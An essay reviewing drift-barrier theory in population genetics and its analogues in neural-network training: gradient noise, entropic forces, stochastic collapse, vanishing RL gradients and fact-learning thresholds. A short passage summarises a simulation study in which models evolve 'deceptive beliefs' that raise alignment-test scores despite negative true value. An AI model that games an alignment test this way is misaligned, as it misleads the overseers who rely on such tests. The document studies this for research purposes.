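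The calculated barrier depends on the size of the available improvements. Liu and Zhang assumed that each one would prevent a tenth of mutations; if each prevented only a thousandth, the barrier would be a hundred times higher. Sung and colleagues estimated that in most of the species they studied, selection should favor an improvement only if it reduces the insertion-deletion rate by more than about 0.1% to 1%. Observed rates could therefore be at the barrier if only tiny improvements remain. The yeast lines are evidence against this, unless large improvements reduce fitness in other ways that the calculation leaves out.

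Liu and Zhang propose that lowering the mutation rate has drawbacks, because accuracy may take time and energy or because a gene that lowers the rate may harm the cell in another way. PSP2, for instance, helps cells recycle their own components when nitrogen is scarce, and deleting it slows growth in some conditions. The accumulation lines also grew 41% more slowly on average than their ancestor, so they don't show that yeast could lower its mutation rate without harm. Liu and Zhang think such drawbacks are the more likely reason for a stable rate above the barrier, and that mutations that increase the rate sometimes raise it further by spreading alongside helpful ones.

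Wei and colleagues reply that the yeast study relied on indirect inference and misread the hypothesis. Deleting MSH2 raised the rate of insertions and deletions 580-fold but the substitution rate only 16-fold, so the lines accumulated a very different mix of mutations from that of natural yeast. They also argue that mutation rates should fluctuate around a drift barrier, so some decreases are expected. But they describe 10 of 13 isolates as having higher rates, with decreases averaging 23%, which doesn't match the counts Liu and Zhang report for their 44 lines.

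The unusual mixture of mutations is a fair objection to the accumulation experiment. But wandering could explain a difference of a few fold, hardly one of 3,000-fold, and it doesn't explain why natural strains are so similar. For yeast, the evidence favors the view that accuracy has some fitness disadvantage. If so, a biologist who knew the size of that disadvantage could predict the mutation rate from fitness alone. At a drift barrier, the biologist would also need to know Ne and the mutation bias.

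### Mammals and other vertebrates

Mutation rates vary much less among animals than across life as a whole. de Manuel and colleagues report that animal rates per site per generation mostly fall within a factor of about ten, although generation times vary about a thousandfold. They accept that differences in Ne may help explain why single-celled eukaryotes have far lower rates than vertebrates. They doubt that the drift barrier explains variation within vertebrates or mammals, where Ne varies less and is associated with other traits, such as lifespan.

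Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2024), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, tried to separate some of these influences. They divided inherited mutations into those that arise before puberty, mostly in the embryo, and those that build up each year afterward in the cells that make sperm and eggs. A mutator that acts only in the embryo adds the same number of mutations however late its carrier reproduces, so selection against it depends on Ne. Selection against a mutator that acts every year after puberty depends on Ne multiplied by generation time.

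In their vertebrate data, Ne was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of generation time. Lengthening the generation time from a mouse's nine months to a human's 30 years would therefore reduce Ne about sixfold but increase the product of Ne and generation time more than sixfold. On this account, humans should have a higher mutation rate than mice in the embryo but a lower yearly rate after puberty. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the human embryonic rate is nearly twice the mouse's and the human yearly rate is about a fifth of the mouse's. Across eight mammals, the embryonic rate rose with generation time and the yearly rate fell.

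The sample is only eight species, and the uncertainty range for the yearly mouse rate runs from a quarter of the estimate to nearly twice it. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that longer gestation could raise embryonic rates and faster metabolism could raise yearly rates in short-lived species. Still, their model shows how two parts of the same trait could respond in opposite ways as Ne falls.

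### Genome size and growth rate

Lynch has also used drift to explain why some species have much larger genomes than others. Extra DNA gives harmful mutations more places to occur, but this disadvantage may be too small for selection to remove the DNA from small populations. In a comparison he published with John Conery, genome size was strongly related to Ne × μ, which they estimated from genetic diversity.

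*Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited* (Whitney, Boussau and colleagues, 2011) reanalyzed data on 29 species. An ordinary regression accounted for 64% of the variation in genome size, but it treated humans as no more closely related to mice than to bacteria. Related species tend to share traits, so a few large groups can look like many independent cases. Six standard regressions that allowed for relatedness accounted for between zero and 9% of the variation, and none found a statistically significant relationship.

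Lynch objected that genome size and diversity evolve too quickly for shared ancestry to matter. Whitney and colleagues answered that the variation left over after the ordinary regression still followed the family tree. Their result depends partly on how they measured relatedness. The two standard regressions that gave every branch equal length fit better than the ordinary one, while the four that based branch lengths on fossils or genetic differences fit worse. The case for drift is therefore considerably weaker for genome size than for insertions and deletions, where the correlation with Ne barely changed after a similar correction.

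Maximum growth rate is closer to what biologists usually mean by a refined trait. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, compared 934 kinds of organism. Among eukaryotes that feed on organic matter, maximum growth rate was about 37% lower for each tenfold increase in body mass. Among bacteria that feed this way, larger species grew faster.

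Existing models based on physical limits, such as how fast nutrients can enter a large cell, predict a steeper decline in eukaryotes. Lynch and colleagues suggest instead that larger eukaryotes have a smaller Ne and accumulate mutations that each slow growth slightly. This is plausible, but the failure of particular physical models doesn't show that drift is responsible. Body size and Ne vary together, so their effects are hard to separate by comparing species of different sizes. Lynch and colleagues allow that physical limits and trade-offs may also contribute.

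### When changing selection looks neutral

Zhang's team (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* that DNA can appear to have evolved without selection even when selection was strong. The team drew on experiments that made many variants of a gene and measured the fitness of each. About 1% of the mutations that changed a protein were helpful. Helpful mutations are so much more likely than others to spread through the whole population that, even at 1%, they should account for about 99% of the protein changes that do. Comparisons between species suggest that the real share is much smaller.

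Their explanation is that the environment changes before most helpful mutations reach fixation, and that a mutation that helps in one environment is often harmful in the next. For example, a variant with a 2% advantage for 100 generations becomes about seven times as common relative to the alternative. If it then has a 3% disadvantage for 100 generations, its relative frequency falls twentyfold. Someone comparing the species' DNA before and after would see neither change. Most of the mutations that become fixed are neutral ones, which the changing environment does not affect. In yeast that evolved for 800 generations, Song and colleagues found fewer helpful changes in a changing environment than in constant ones.

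In the peer-review file published with the paper, reviewers asked whether the cutoff for calling a mutation helpful was too lenient and whether the genes studied were typical of the genome. One noted that the researchers had sequenced single clones, so some mutations they counted as fixed may not have spread through the whole population. Another said the model works best when environments change at a particular pace, because helpful mutations reach fixation if the change is slower and barely spread if it is faster. Zhang cautioned, according to SciTechDaily, that the fitness data came from yeast and E. coli and that multicellular organisms may differ.

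Changes that look neutral over a million years may include some that selection strongly favored for a few hundred generations at a time. A trait that appears unselected may therefore have been useful in an environment that no longer exists. A long-term average would not distinguish such a trait from one produced by drift. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow variants over short periods and test their effects in several environments.

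### What comparisons and experiments can show

Comparisons between species cover far more time and a wider range of natural conditions than any experiment. They can show whether refinement tends to increase with Ne, but Ne varies together with body size, generation time and other traits. A strong correlation could result from a drift barrier, but it could also arise if accuracy happens to have greater drawbacks in species with a small Ne.

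In experiments, researchers can set Ne and change one condition at a time. Replicate populations, like training runs repeated with different seeds, show how much outcomes differ by chance. But Wei and colleagues studied only two populations for most combinations of treatment and starting strain, too few to measure this variation well. Experiments are also short compared with the time a natural population takes to settle near its drift barrier.

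Mutation-accumulation lines show what happens to a trait when selection almost stops. If the trait's average shifts, selection was probably holding it in place. If the lines spread apart but the average stays the same, selection may still have been preventing changes in both directions, so the average alone isn't enough to tell. Researchers can then compare the lines with natural populations, allowing for the number of generations that separate them. If the natural populations differ much less than expected from the lines, selection has probably maintained the trait, even if its function is still unknown.

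## Theory of training: when noise overrides the gradient

To apply the drift barrier to trained models, we need to know what in training corresponds to drift. Gradient noise is the obvious candidate, but mathematical comparisons of evolution and training disagree about whether it fits. One treats gradient noise as a changing environment, which is a form of selection. This matters because gradient noise often favors particular outcomes, while drift favors none.

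### From mutation to gradients

Natural selection can follow a gradient without calculating it. Suppose a genome is a list of continuous numbers, like a network's parameters, and each mutation is a tiny step in a random direction. Each mutant competes with an exact copy of its parent, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. Mutants that step up the fitness slope survive more often than those that step down, and sideways steps cancel out, so on average the lineage moves in the direction of the gradient.

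*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) discusses a 2021 result of this kind by Whitelam and colleagues, who analyzed random mutations to a neural network's parameters. A rule from physics accepts every helpful mutation and some harmful ones. This process approximates gradient descent plus noise of equal size in every direction. If mutations have variance μ² and β measures how strictly the rule rejects harmful ones, the learning rate is β × μ² and the noise variance is μ². Drift corresponds to heat here, much as a small population resembled a hot system in Sella and Hirsh's formula.

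Unlike random mutations, gradient noise in ordinary training can be correlated across parameters. Suppose two parameters have no average effect on the loss, but every example that pushes one up also pushes the other up. Each batch will then move both in the same direction. Random mutations would move them independently, because survival in the mutation model depends only on average fitness. Training noise can therefore change two habits together when the same examples affect both.

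Step sizes differ too. In gradient descent, the step is the learning rate times the gradient. In the mutation model, it depends on the size of the mutations and on how sharply the chance of survival rises with fitness. The two also match exactly only for infinitely small steps, while training often works best with fairly large ones. These differences matter for predicting which behaviors the randomness will affect, though they may not matter for the general point that selection climbs a slope with some randomness.

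### Three accounts of the noise

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, divides any change in a population or a model into four parts:

change in θ = M × f + b + ξ.

The force, f, is how steeply performance rises with each parameter. The metric, M, sets how far each parameter moves in response. In a population, M is the amount of variation, since selection can't act on a trait that is the same in everyone. In simple gradient descent, M is the learning rate. The bias, b, is steady change from other causes, such as weight decay. The noise, ξ, averages zero.

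The equation comes from geneticist George Price's equation, which is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies its four parts for a particular case. For gradient descent on batches, Frank treats the noise as sampling error, with variance inversely proportional to batch size. Noise dominates when the gradient flattens, which is also when a trait nears its drift barrier. But Frank adds the noise term to complete the equation rather than deriving it from chance in reproduction.

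Grimmer criticizes this omission and derives drift separately. The derivation starts with a huge asexual population whose average genotype moves in each generation by

genetic variance × gradient of log fitness.

The variance acts as the learning rate, and a batch of data corresponds to one generation's environment. The environment differs from one generation to the next, so the gradient does too, and the population climbs unsteadily. On this account, gradient noise is fluctuating selection, and ordinary training contains no drift.

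Drift appears when a researcher follows only part of the population. Mutation keeps widening the range of genotypes, and the equations stay simple only while that range is narrow. After each generation, the simulation therefore picks a narrower subgroup at random and follows its descendants. The subgroup's average differs by chance from that of the whole group, and this difference is the drift. Its variance is

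mutation variance − change in the learning rate.

With a constant learning rate, drift variance equals mutation variance. When the learning rate falls, drift must increase because the simulation requires narrower subgroups. Anyone simulating evolution this way with gradient descent must add the extra noise deliberately.

Grimmer acknowledges that this is an unusual meaning of drift. Biologists normally use the word for chance events in a finite population, whereas Grimmer's total population responds deterministically to its environments. Still, it is useful to distinguish drift from fluctuating selection. Having more individuals reduces drift, but it does not reduce the severity of a drought that affects them all. A larger batch reduces gradient noise because it averages over more examples. If examples are environments, batch size is closer to the number of environments that a generation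 experiences than to the number of individuals in it.

Grimmer also suggests testing whether a trait needs drift by comparing simulations that always follow the most typical subgroup with ones that pick subgroups at random. Selection is enough to explain a trait that reliably evolves in the first kind, but drift is essential if the trait evolves only in the second. A comparable check on a neural network would be to retrain it with much larger batches and see whether the behavior still appears.

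A finite population gives a closer link between batches and drift. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, model individuals that each encounter a randomly assigned environment in every generation. A well-adapted individual may land in a bad one, so luck has more influence on who reproduces. When selection is strong and mutation is weak, the effective population size is roughly

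Ne = N / (1 + V/F²),

where N is the number of individuals, F is average fitness and V is the variance of fitness across environments. If the standard deviation of fitness is half the average, Ne is 20% below N. If it equals the average, Ne is half of N.

The sampling also favors some genotypes over others. In simulations with 128 individuals and 100 environments, Ferretti and colleagues found more generalists than in populations where every individual experienced the average environment. The generalists had lower average fitness, but their fitness varied less. The closest parallel in training is a program that draws each batch from a single kind of data. If every batch mixes all kinds, the differences between batches largely average out, and generalists lose most of their advantage.

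None of these derivations gives a neural network an effective population size that a developer could look up. They also differ on where drift comes from. Grimmer separates it from batch noise, while Ferretti and colleagues find that sampling environments increases it. But we can still roughly estimate when training shapes a behavior by comparing the steady pull of the gradient with the size of the noise, without deciding what to call drift.

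*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies population genetics at the level of whole models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and models that score well on an alignment test contribute more copies to the next generation. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. In the simplest simulations, deceptive beliefs made up about 35% of the final total when scores were unrelated to true value, and none of it when the two matched perfectly.

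Chance affected which beliefs spread, particularly without mutation. Eicher also suggests that low-scoring beliefs can spread alongside high-scoring ones when the same test questions activate both, much as linked genes are inherited together. This work describes how developers' choices might shape successive populations of models, but not which behaviors training left undetermined in a single model.

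### A toy model of a rare behavior

The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration and is not an estimate for any real model. Suppose one parameter governs what a model does in a rare situation, and let d be the parameter's distance from its best value. When the situation comes up, the gradient pulls the parameter toward that value with strength h × d. The situation comes up in a share p of examples, so the average pull is p × h × d.

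The same parameter serves other purposes in all the other examples. Suppose those examples push it up as often as down. If σ is the typical size of one example's push and B is the batch size, they add noise with variance σ²/B to the gradient at each step.

Take h = σ = 1, a batch size of 100, a learning rate of 0.01, 100,000 steps and a starting distance of 1. Noise moves the parameter by about 0.001 per step, the learning rate divided by √100. Random moves partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Over the whole run, the total is typically 0.001 × √100,000, or about 0.32.

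The pull always points the same way, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps until the parameter nears its best value. At p = 0.00001, it moves the parameter by 0.01 × 0.00001 × 100,000 = 0.01, about a thirtieth as far as the noise does. At p = 0.01, the parameter reaches its best value well before the end of the run and then typically stays within about 0.07 of it.

| Exposure frequency | Relevant examples in the run | Movement from the pull | Typical movement from noise | Runs that end in the right direction from the start |
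|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.071 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.208 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 3,162 | 3,162 | 0.27 | 0.272 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.301 | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.315 | 51% |

The pull and the noise balance near

p = σ / (h × d × √(B × steps)),

or about 1 in 3,200. As in genetics, the barrier is a fairly narrow zone. A tenfold increase in exposure, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, raises the share of runs that end in the right direction from 62% to 99.9%. At 1 in 100,000, a hundred relevant examples leave the outcome close to a coin toss.

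B × steps is the total number of training examples. With 100 times as much data, the threshold would fall tenfold, to about 1 in 32,000. But the run would need about 32,000 relevant examples instead of 3,200, because the extra data would also add noise. The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies the pull and the noise equally.

A small h has the same effect as a small p. If p were 1 and h were 0.0001, as might be true of the coding model's full stops, the pull would be as weak as in the table's row for 1 in 10,000.

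The learning rate does matter once the pull has had time to balance the noise. The parameter's typical distance from its best value then settles at

√(learning rate × σ² / (2 × B × p × h)).

The long-run distribution has the same form as Sella and Hirsh's, with 2B/(learning rate × σ²) in place of 4Ne. Batch size divided by learning rate is therefore the closest match to population size in this model, and the numbers above correspond to an Ne of 5,000. The typical distance reaches 1, the parameter's starting distance, when p is about 1 in 20,000. Training longer at the same learning rate and batch size would not refine a rarer behavior beyond that level.

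But few rare behaviors would reach this long-run state. For a behavior with a frequency of 1 in 20,000, the pull would need about two million steps to cover most of the distance, which is twenty times the length of the run. A rare behavior may therefore be poorly refined because the run ended too soon, unlike a trait in a population that has settled at its drift barrier. Developers often lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which reduces fluctuations in parameters that have already settled but also slows those that still have far to go.

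Weight decay with a strength of 0.0001 would shrink the parameter by a millionth at each step, or by about 10% over the run. If the parameter starts at 1 and its best value is 2, weight decay alone would lower it by about 0.1, whereas the gradient at p = 0.00001 would raise it by only 0.01. With both acting, the parameter would eventually settle at 9% of its best value for p = 0.00001, at half for p = 0.0001 and at 99% for p = 0.01.

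Frank notes that, in general, parameters end up close to zero if they improve performance only weakly. Weight decay thus resembles mutation bias. It pushes parameters in the same direction in every run, so several models might share a disposition that their training objective never favored.

The least realistic assumption is probably that other data push the parameter equally in both directions. If their average push were 0.001, a thousandth of one example's typical push, they could move the parameter by a full unit over the run. This movement would usually stop once the model fit those data, but by then the parameter might be far from its best value for the rare situation. Transfer from other behaviors could therefore matter more than noise.

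### Parameters that other data rarely touch

The toy model also assumes that many other examples affect the parameter. Suppose only the rare situation does. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the run would include 100 relevant examples. The pull would still move the parameter by 0.01, but if the examples' pushes varied with a standard deviation of 1, noise would move it by only about 0.001. The parameter would almost certainly move in the right direction, but it would cover only 1% of the distance.

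The disposition's final value would depend almost entirely on where it started, and weight decay could still outweigh the pull. Two runs with different starting parameters would end up with different dispositions, while two that differed only in data order would end up with nearly the same one. Both situations leave a behavior effectively unselected, but they call for different predictions. A developer who knows the starting point could predict the behavior well when only the data order differs.

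The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates, can change this calculation. Adam, a standard optimizer, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. A parameter with small or infrequent gradients can therefore change much more per step than it would in simple gradient descent.

Noise from data irrelevant to a task can change how a network represents the task's inputs, even after the network has learned the task. Pashakhanloo, in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks that kept learning after their performance had stabilized. One network, with 50 inputs and 30 outputs, learned to represent the 30 directions in which its inputs varied most and to ignore the remaining 20. The ignored directions produced no output, but they slowly changed how the network represented the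 other 30.

This happened because each update depended on the relevant part of the input multiplied by the irrelevant part. An input with only one of the two caused no change, but one with both pushed the network slightly away from its solution. Later updates restored its performance without returning the representation to exactly where it had been. For small amounts of irrelevant variation, the rate of drift was approximately

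η³ × v² × (m − 1) × (n − m) / 8,

where η is the learning rate, v is the variance of the input in each irrelevant direction, n is the number of inputs and m is the number of outputs. Doubling v makes the drift four times as fast, and halving the learning rate makes it eight times as slow. Pashakhanloo found that irrelevant input also caused drift in networks trained by gradient descent, although the exact formula differed.

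The result supports the toy model's assumption that data from elsewhere act as noise, but its implications for behavior are less clear, as with Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's study. A rare behavior might be more exposed to drift if it relies on a representation that training on common tasks can rearrange without harming those tasks. Common examples would keep the common tasks working after each change, but few examples would correct the rare behavior. The study did not test this.

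### Noise that favors some outcomes

Unlike drift, gradient noise can favor one of two solutions that have the same loss. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that training in separate steps on random batches approximately minimizes

loss + weight-decay penalty + (η/4) × average squared size of the batch gradient.

The last term arises because each finite step uses the slope at its starting point, even though the slope changes along the step. The resulting error grows with the size of the batch gradient. The average squared size of that gradient also includes its variance between batches, so the term penalizes solutions where gradients differ from batch to batch. Ziyin and colleagues call the term's effect an entropic force, after forces in physics that come from random motion.

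In a common type of network, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves the outputs, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The entropic force still favors some scalings over others, and without weight decay it pushes the two layers toward the scaling at which their gradients have the same average squared size. As the theory predicts, gradients grew in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, when the researchers first reduced its learning rate. A second reduction had little effect, which they attribute to the learning rate already being very small.

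Ferretti and colleagues' evolving populations favored genotypes whose fitness varied little between environments, much as the entropic force favors parameters whose gradients vary little between batches. Grimmer mentions a related finding in digital organisms, called survival of the flattest, in which high mutation rates favor genotypes that tolerate mutations over those with the highest fitness. So even if two behaviors earn the same reward, training may not produce them equally often.

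The entropic force doesn't act on a parameter that no training example uses. Such a parameter always has a gradient of zero and doesn't affect the other gradients, so the extra term is the same whatever its value, and only weight decay would move it.

Noise can even push a network toward a solution with a higher loss. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a network can get stuck in simpler forms of itself. A neuron is a unit that combines several inputs into one output. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, in many networks their gradients are also zero, so no batch can bring the neuron back into use. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, every update changes them equally, so they remain identical.

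Near such a state, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it, which draws the network closer. For example, suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1, but one step of each kind leaves the weight at 75% of its original value. After many steps, the weight will almost certainly be close to zero. The gradient can prevent this only if it makes the weight grow faster than the noise makes it shrink.

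Chen and colleagues worked out the threshold for a simple network that learns to imitate another. The relationship between inputs and outputs breaks down into separate patterns, each with its own strength. Training never learns a pattern whose strength is below

η × ζ² / 2,

where η is the learning rate and ζ is the size of the gradient noise. With ζ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.005. A pattern that occurs in few examples contributes little to the overall relationship, so it is more likely to fall below this level.

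This is among the closest parallels to a drift barrier in the theory of training, except that below the threshold the network moves reliably toward ignoring the pattern rather than drifting at random. Repeated runs could therefore agree closely on how to handle a rare situation, because all of them treat it like an ordinary one.

Reducing the learning rate lowers the threshold and makes some patterns learnable. But the longer the network has trained at the high rate, the closer the weights for those patterns are to zero and the longer they take to grow back. In this model, a developer who wanted the network to learn a weak pattern would do better to reduce the learning rate early. Chen and colleagues were interested in the benefit of ignoring weak patterns, which are often errors in the data. A network that ignores them performs better on new examples.

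Chen and colleagues also looked for collapse in two standard image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many neurons in some layers had nearly identical weights, and higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects. The experiments show that networks become simpler under noisy training but did not test whether rare behaviors disappear. The mathematical analysis does not cover transformers, the type of network behind most language models, although the researchers expect much of it to apply to them too.

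### Rare actions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses that it produces itself. It gives each possible action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If q is an action's probability, the gradient of expected reward with respect to its logit is

q × (reward for the action − average reward).

The difference in parentheses is the action's advantage. An action therefore gets almost no signal if the model almost never takes it, however good it is, and none if it earns the same reward as its alternatives.

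Suppose the coding model that finds a copy of itself in a file can either wait, which always leads to success, or overwrite the copy's edits, which succeeds half the time. If success earns a reward of 1 and the model waits once in 10,000 attempts, the gradient on the logit for waiting is about 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005. If the model waited half the time, the gradient would be 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, or 2,500 times as large. Fine-tuning on a written example of waiting instead raises the logit with a gradient of 1 − q, where q is the probability that the model waits, so this gradient is largest when the model almost never waits.

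Natural selection is also slow to spread a rare variant, but much less so. A rare variant's frequency grows at a rate proportional to the frequency itself. If the model can adjust the logits of two actions directly, the rare action's probability grows at a rate proportional to its square, because a low probability both weakens the gradient on the logit and makes the probability less sensitive to the logit. If the selection coefficient equals the learning rate times the difference in reward, an action takes about 2,000 times as long as a variant to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

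A language model chooses a long sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so its possible actions are whole responses. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general limit for this case. For a given prompt, the size of the gradient of expected reward is at most

6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3).

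Here L is the length of the response in tokens and γ is the greatest sensitivity of the model's logits to its parameters. The standard deviation measures how much the reward varies across the model's own responses to the prompt. When it is close to zero, so is the gradient, even if a much better response exists.

The gradient for a prompt can nearly vanish even when the model's responses vary, because thousands of differently worded answers may all earn the same poor reward. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, to which such a prompt still contributes almost nothing. Razin and colleagues extended the result to PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method. Fine-tuning on written examples has no such limit, since its gradient need not vanish while the loss is still high.

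In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer method, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that a group with identical rewards therefore contributes exactly zero gradient. Many versions also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward but can't create a difference when all the rewards are the same.

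If attempts are independent, the chance that a behavior with probability q appears in none of a group's K attempts is (1 − q)^K. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for groups with no correct answer. With 16 attempts, about 18.5% of groups contain no success if the model succeeds a tenth of the time, and 2.8% if it succeeds a fifth of the time. A behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only about 0.16% of groups of 16 (1 − 0.9999^16). The other 99.84% provide no information about the reward it would receive.

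When the behavior does appear, training may reinforce it strongly. If it produces the only success in a group of 16, that success has an advantage of 15/16, while each failure has an advantage of −1/16. The update makes the behavior more likely to appear in later groups. An early success can therefore have a lasting effect, and two runs may diverge because only one of them had it. Chance similarly affects whether a helpful mutation spreads while it is still rare.

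GRPO also adds noise to habits that don't affect the reward. Mishra and colleagues show that when the reward depends only on the final result, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Suppose two of the coding model's eight attempts pass the tests, and both happen to end their comments with full stops. The full stops get as much credit as the code that solved the task. Over many groups, such accidents should cancel out if the habit is unrelated to success, but until they do, they resemble the hitchhiking of mutators with helpful mutations.

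Even when all the sampled responses to a prompt get the same reward, the model's response to that prompt still changes, because updates from other prompts move the parameters they share. Many training programs also penalize the model for departing too far from a reference model, often the one it started as. The penalty works like weight decay, except that it pulls the model toward the reference model's behavior instead of its parameters toward zero.

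The coding model may rarely meet its own copy, and when it does, it may rarely wait, which is the better response. If it meets a copy in one task in 10,000 and waits in one of every 10,000 attempts at such tasks, a group of 16 attempts will include waiting only about once in six million tasks. Even then, waiting affects training only if the attempts in that group earn different rewards. Until that happens, the model's behavior in this situation depends on its pretraining and on what it learns from other tasks.

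## Experiments that vary how often a behavior is trained

Experiments with facts measure the effect of exposure on learning most cleanly, because a researcher can invent a fact, choose how often it appears in the training data and check whether the model can recall it afterward. A disposition, such as waiting while another program edits a file, is harder to isolate because many other tasks shape it. The experiments on facts and words mostly show that models learn rare material poorly, but they suggest several causes, some of which don't involve noise.

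### The learnability threshold

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed training OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the training data. Forty passages appeared ten times each, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared ten times but in different words each time, and the last forty appeared once.

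For each passage, the team prepared 15 sentences that ended in a key phrase. Some came straight from the passage, some paraphrased it and some combined several of its statements. The team then tracked the log probability that the model assigned to that phrase. Each exposure to the passage raised the log probability within a few dozen steps, but it fell again as training continued on other text.

To measure forgetting, the researchers calculated how much of the total gain remained at each step after the last peak. On a logarithmic scale, the remaining share fell in a nearly straight line:

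share lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

For repeated passages in the seven-billion-parameter model, a was about 0.25 midway through training, so the model lost about a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

Extending the line until nothing remains gives an estimate of what Chang and colleagues call the learnability threshold. If a fact reappears only after a gap longer than this, the model has already lost the earlier gain, so training for longer would never teach it the fact. At the midpoint, the estimate was about 105 billion tokens, so an evenly spaced fact would have to appear about 15 times in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens.

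| Tokens already seen | Estimated threshold, batches of 2,048 sequences | Estimated threshold, batches of 128 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 102 billion tokens (24,000 steps) | 8.7 billion tokens (33,000 steps) |
| 500 billion | 105 billion tokens (25,000 steps) | 2.8 billion tokens (11,000 steps) |
| 1.5 trillion | 389 billion tokens (93,000 steps) | 4.2 billion tokens (16,000 steps) |

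Chang and colleagues extrapolated these thresholds and did not test any fact at gaps close to them. They followed the passages for about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so with the larger batches the line extends at least 16 times further than the data. A straight line on this scale has to reach zero, but real forgetting might level off and leave a little for later exposures to build on. That remainder might not help much, because if a tenth of the accumulated gain survived each gap, the total would settle at only 1.11 times the gain from a single exposure. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the true threshold may differ from their estimate and vary between kinds of fact.

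The estimates show that the limit depends on how developers train the model. Gains lasted longer late in training, when the learning rate was less than half its midpoint value, but this advantage disappeared when the learning rate was the same throughout. Measured in tokens, smaller batches shortened the threshold 37-fold at the midpoint. Measured in steps, they shortened it only about 2.3-fold at the midpoint and lengthened it early in training. Much of the apparent benefit of large batches therefore comes from the model taking fewer steps between exposures, which gives it fewer chances to forget.

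The noise in the toy model pushed a parameter up as often as down, but this kind of forgetting shrank the average gain across many facts, more as weight decay would. The probability of a rare fact may therefore tend to return to its starting value instead of drifting away from it.

### Rare facts that models learn anyway

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia. They labeled mentions of people, places and things throughout the text, including indirect ones such as "the team", so they could count the passages that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. They tested a billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps to see which questions it had started or stopped answering correctly.

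The model generally did better on facts that appeared more often. But it learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages between tests, and it forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. So frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model knows at a given moment.

This is weak evidence against a learnability threshold, because ten passages in 20,000 steps is one every 2,000 steps on average, well within the estimates for OLMo. The model may also have guessed some answers. For example, it could infer a person's likely religion from their country. Gottesman and colleagues found different patterns of learning for different kinds of fact, as we would expect if some are easier to infer than others. Their model also learned the most during the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models forget more slowly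 at low learning rates.

Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. For the most frequent facts, the model was more often right when passages named both the subject and the answer, so a passage that refers to someone only as "he" may teach less than one that gives the name. Counting exposures is likely to be even harder for a disposition than for a fact. If two programs compete for a file in one example and for a database or a printer in others, it isn't obvious which examples count as the same situation.

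### Does earlier exposure help?

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested whether models learn new facts more easily about subjects that appeared often in their earlier training data. They chose 100 people and places, half of them common in OLMo's original training data and half much rarer. They then trained OLMo and two Llama models for ten passes over about 9,200 updated Wikipedia articles, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. After each pass, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place.

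Although the loss fell steadily, the models repeatedly learned and forgot the common people and places, and the rare ones showed little lasting improvement. A person or place counted as learned when the model scored at least 60% on questions about it. In a longer test of the smallest model, recall peaked at about 38% after three to five passes and then fell to between 20% and 23%, even though training on the relevant articles continued for 100 passes.

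The difference is much smaller in average scores. At its best checkpoint, OLMo had gained 7 percentage points on common people and places, reaching 56%, and 9 points on rare ones, reaching 42%. The smallest Llama model gained 12 points on common subjects and 11 on rare ones. Rare subjects started so far behind that similar gains left most of them below the 60% cutoff. So the study shows that models know less about rare subjects and seldom reach a reliable level on them, but it doesn't show that new training has almost no effect on that knowledge.

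Even the "rare" people and places had each appeared in at least 1,000 documents in OLMo's original data, and the new training included articles about all of them. The results therefore concern how past exposure affects later learning and can't test whether there is a threshold for exposures within a single run.

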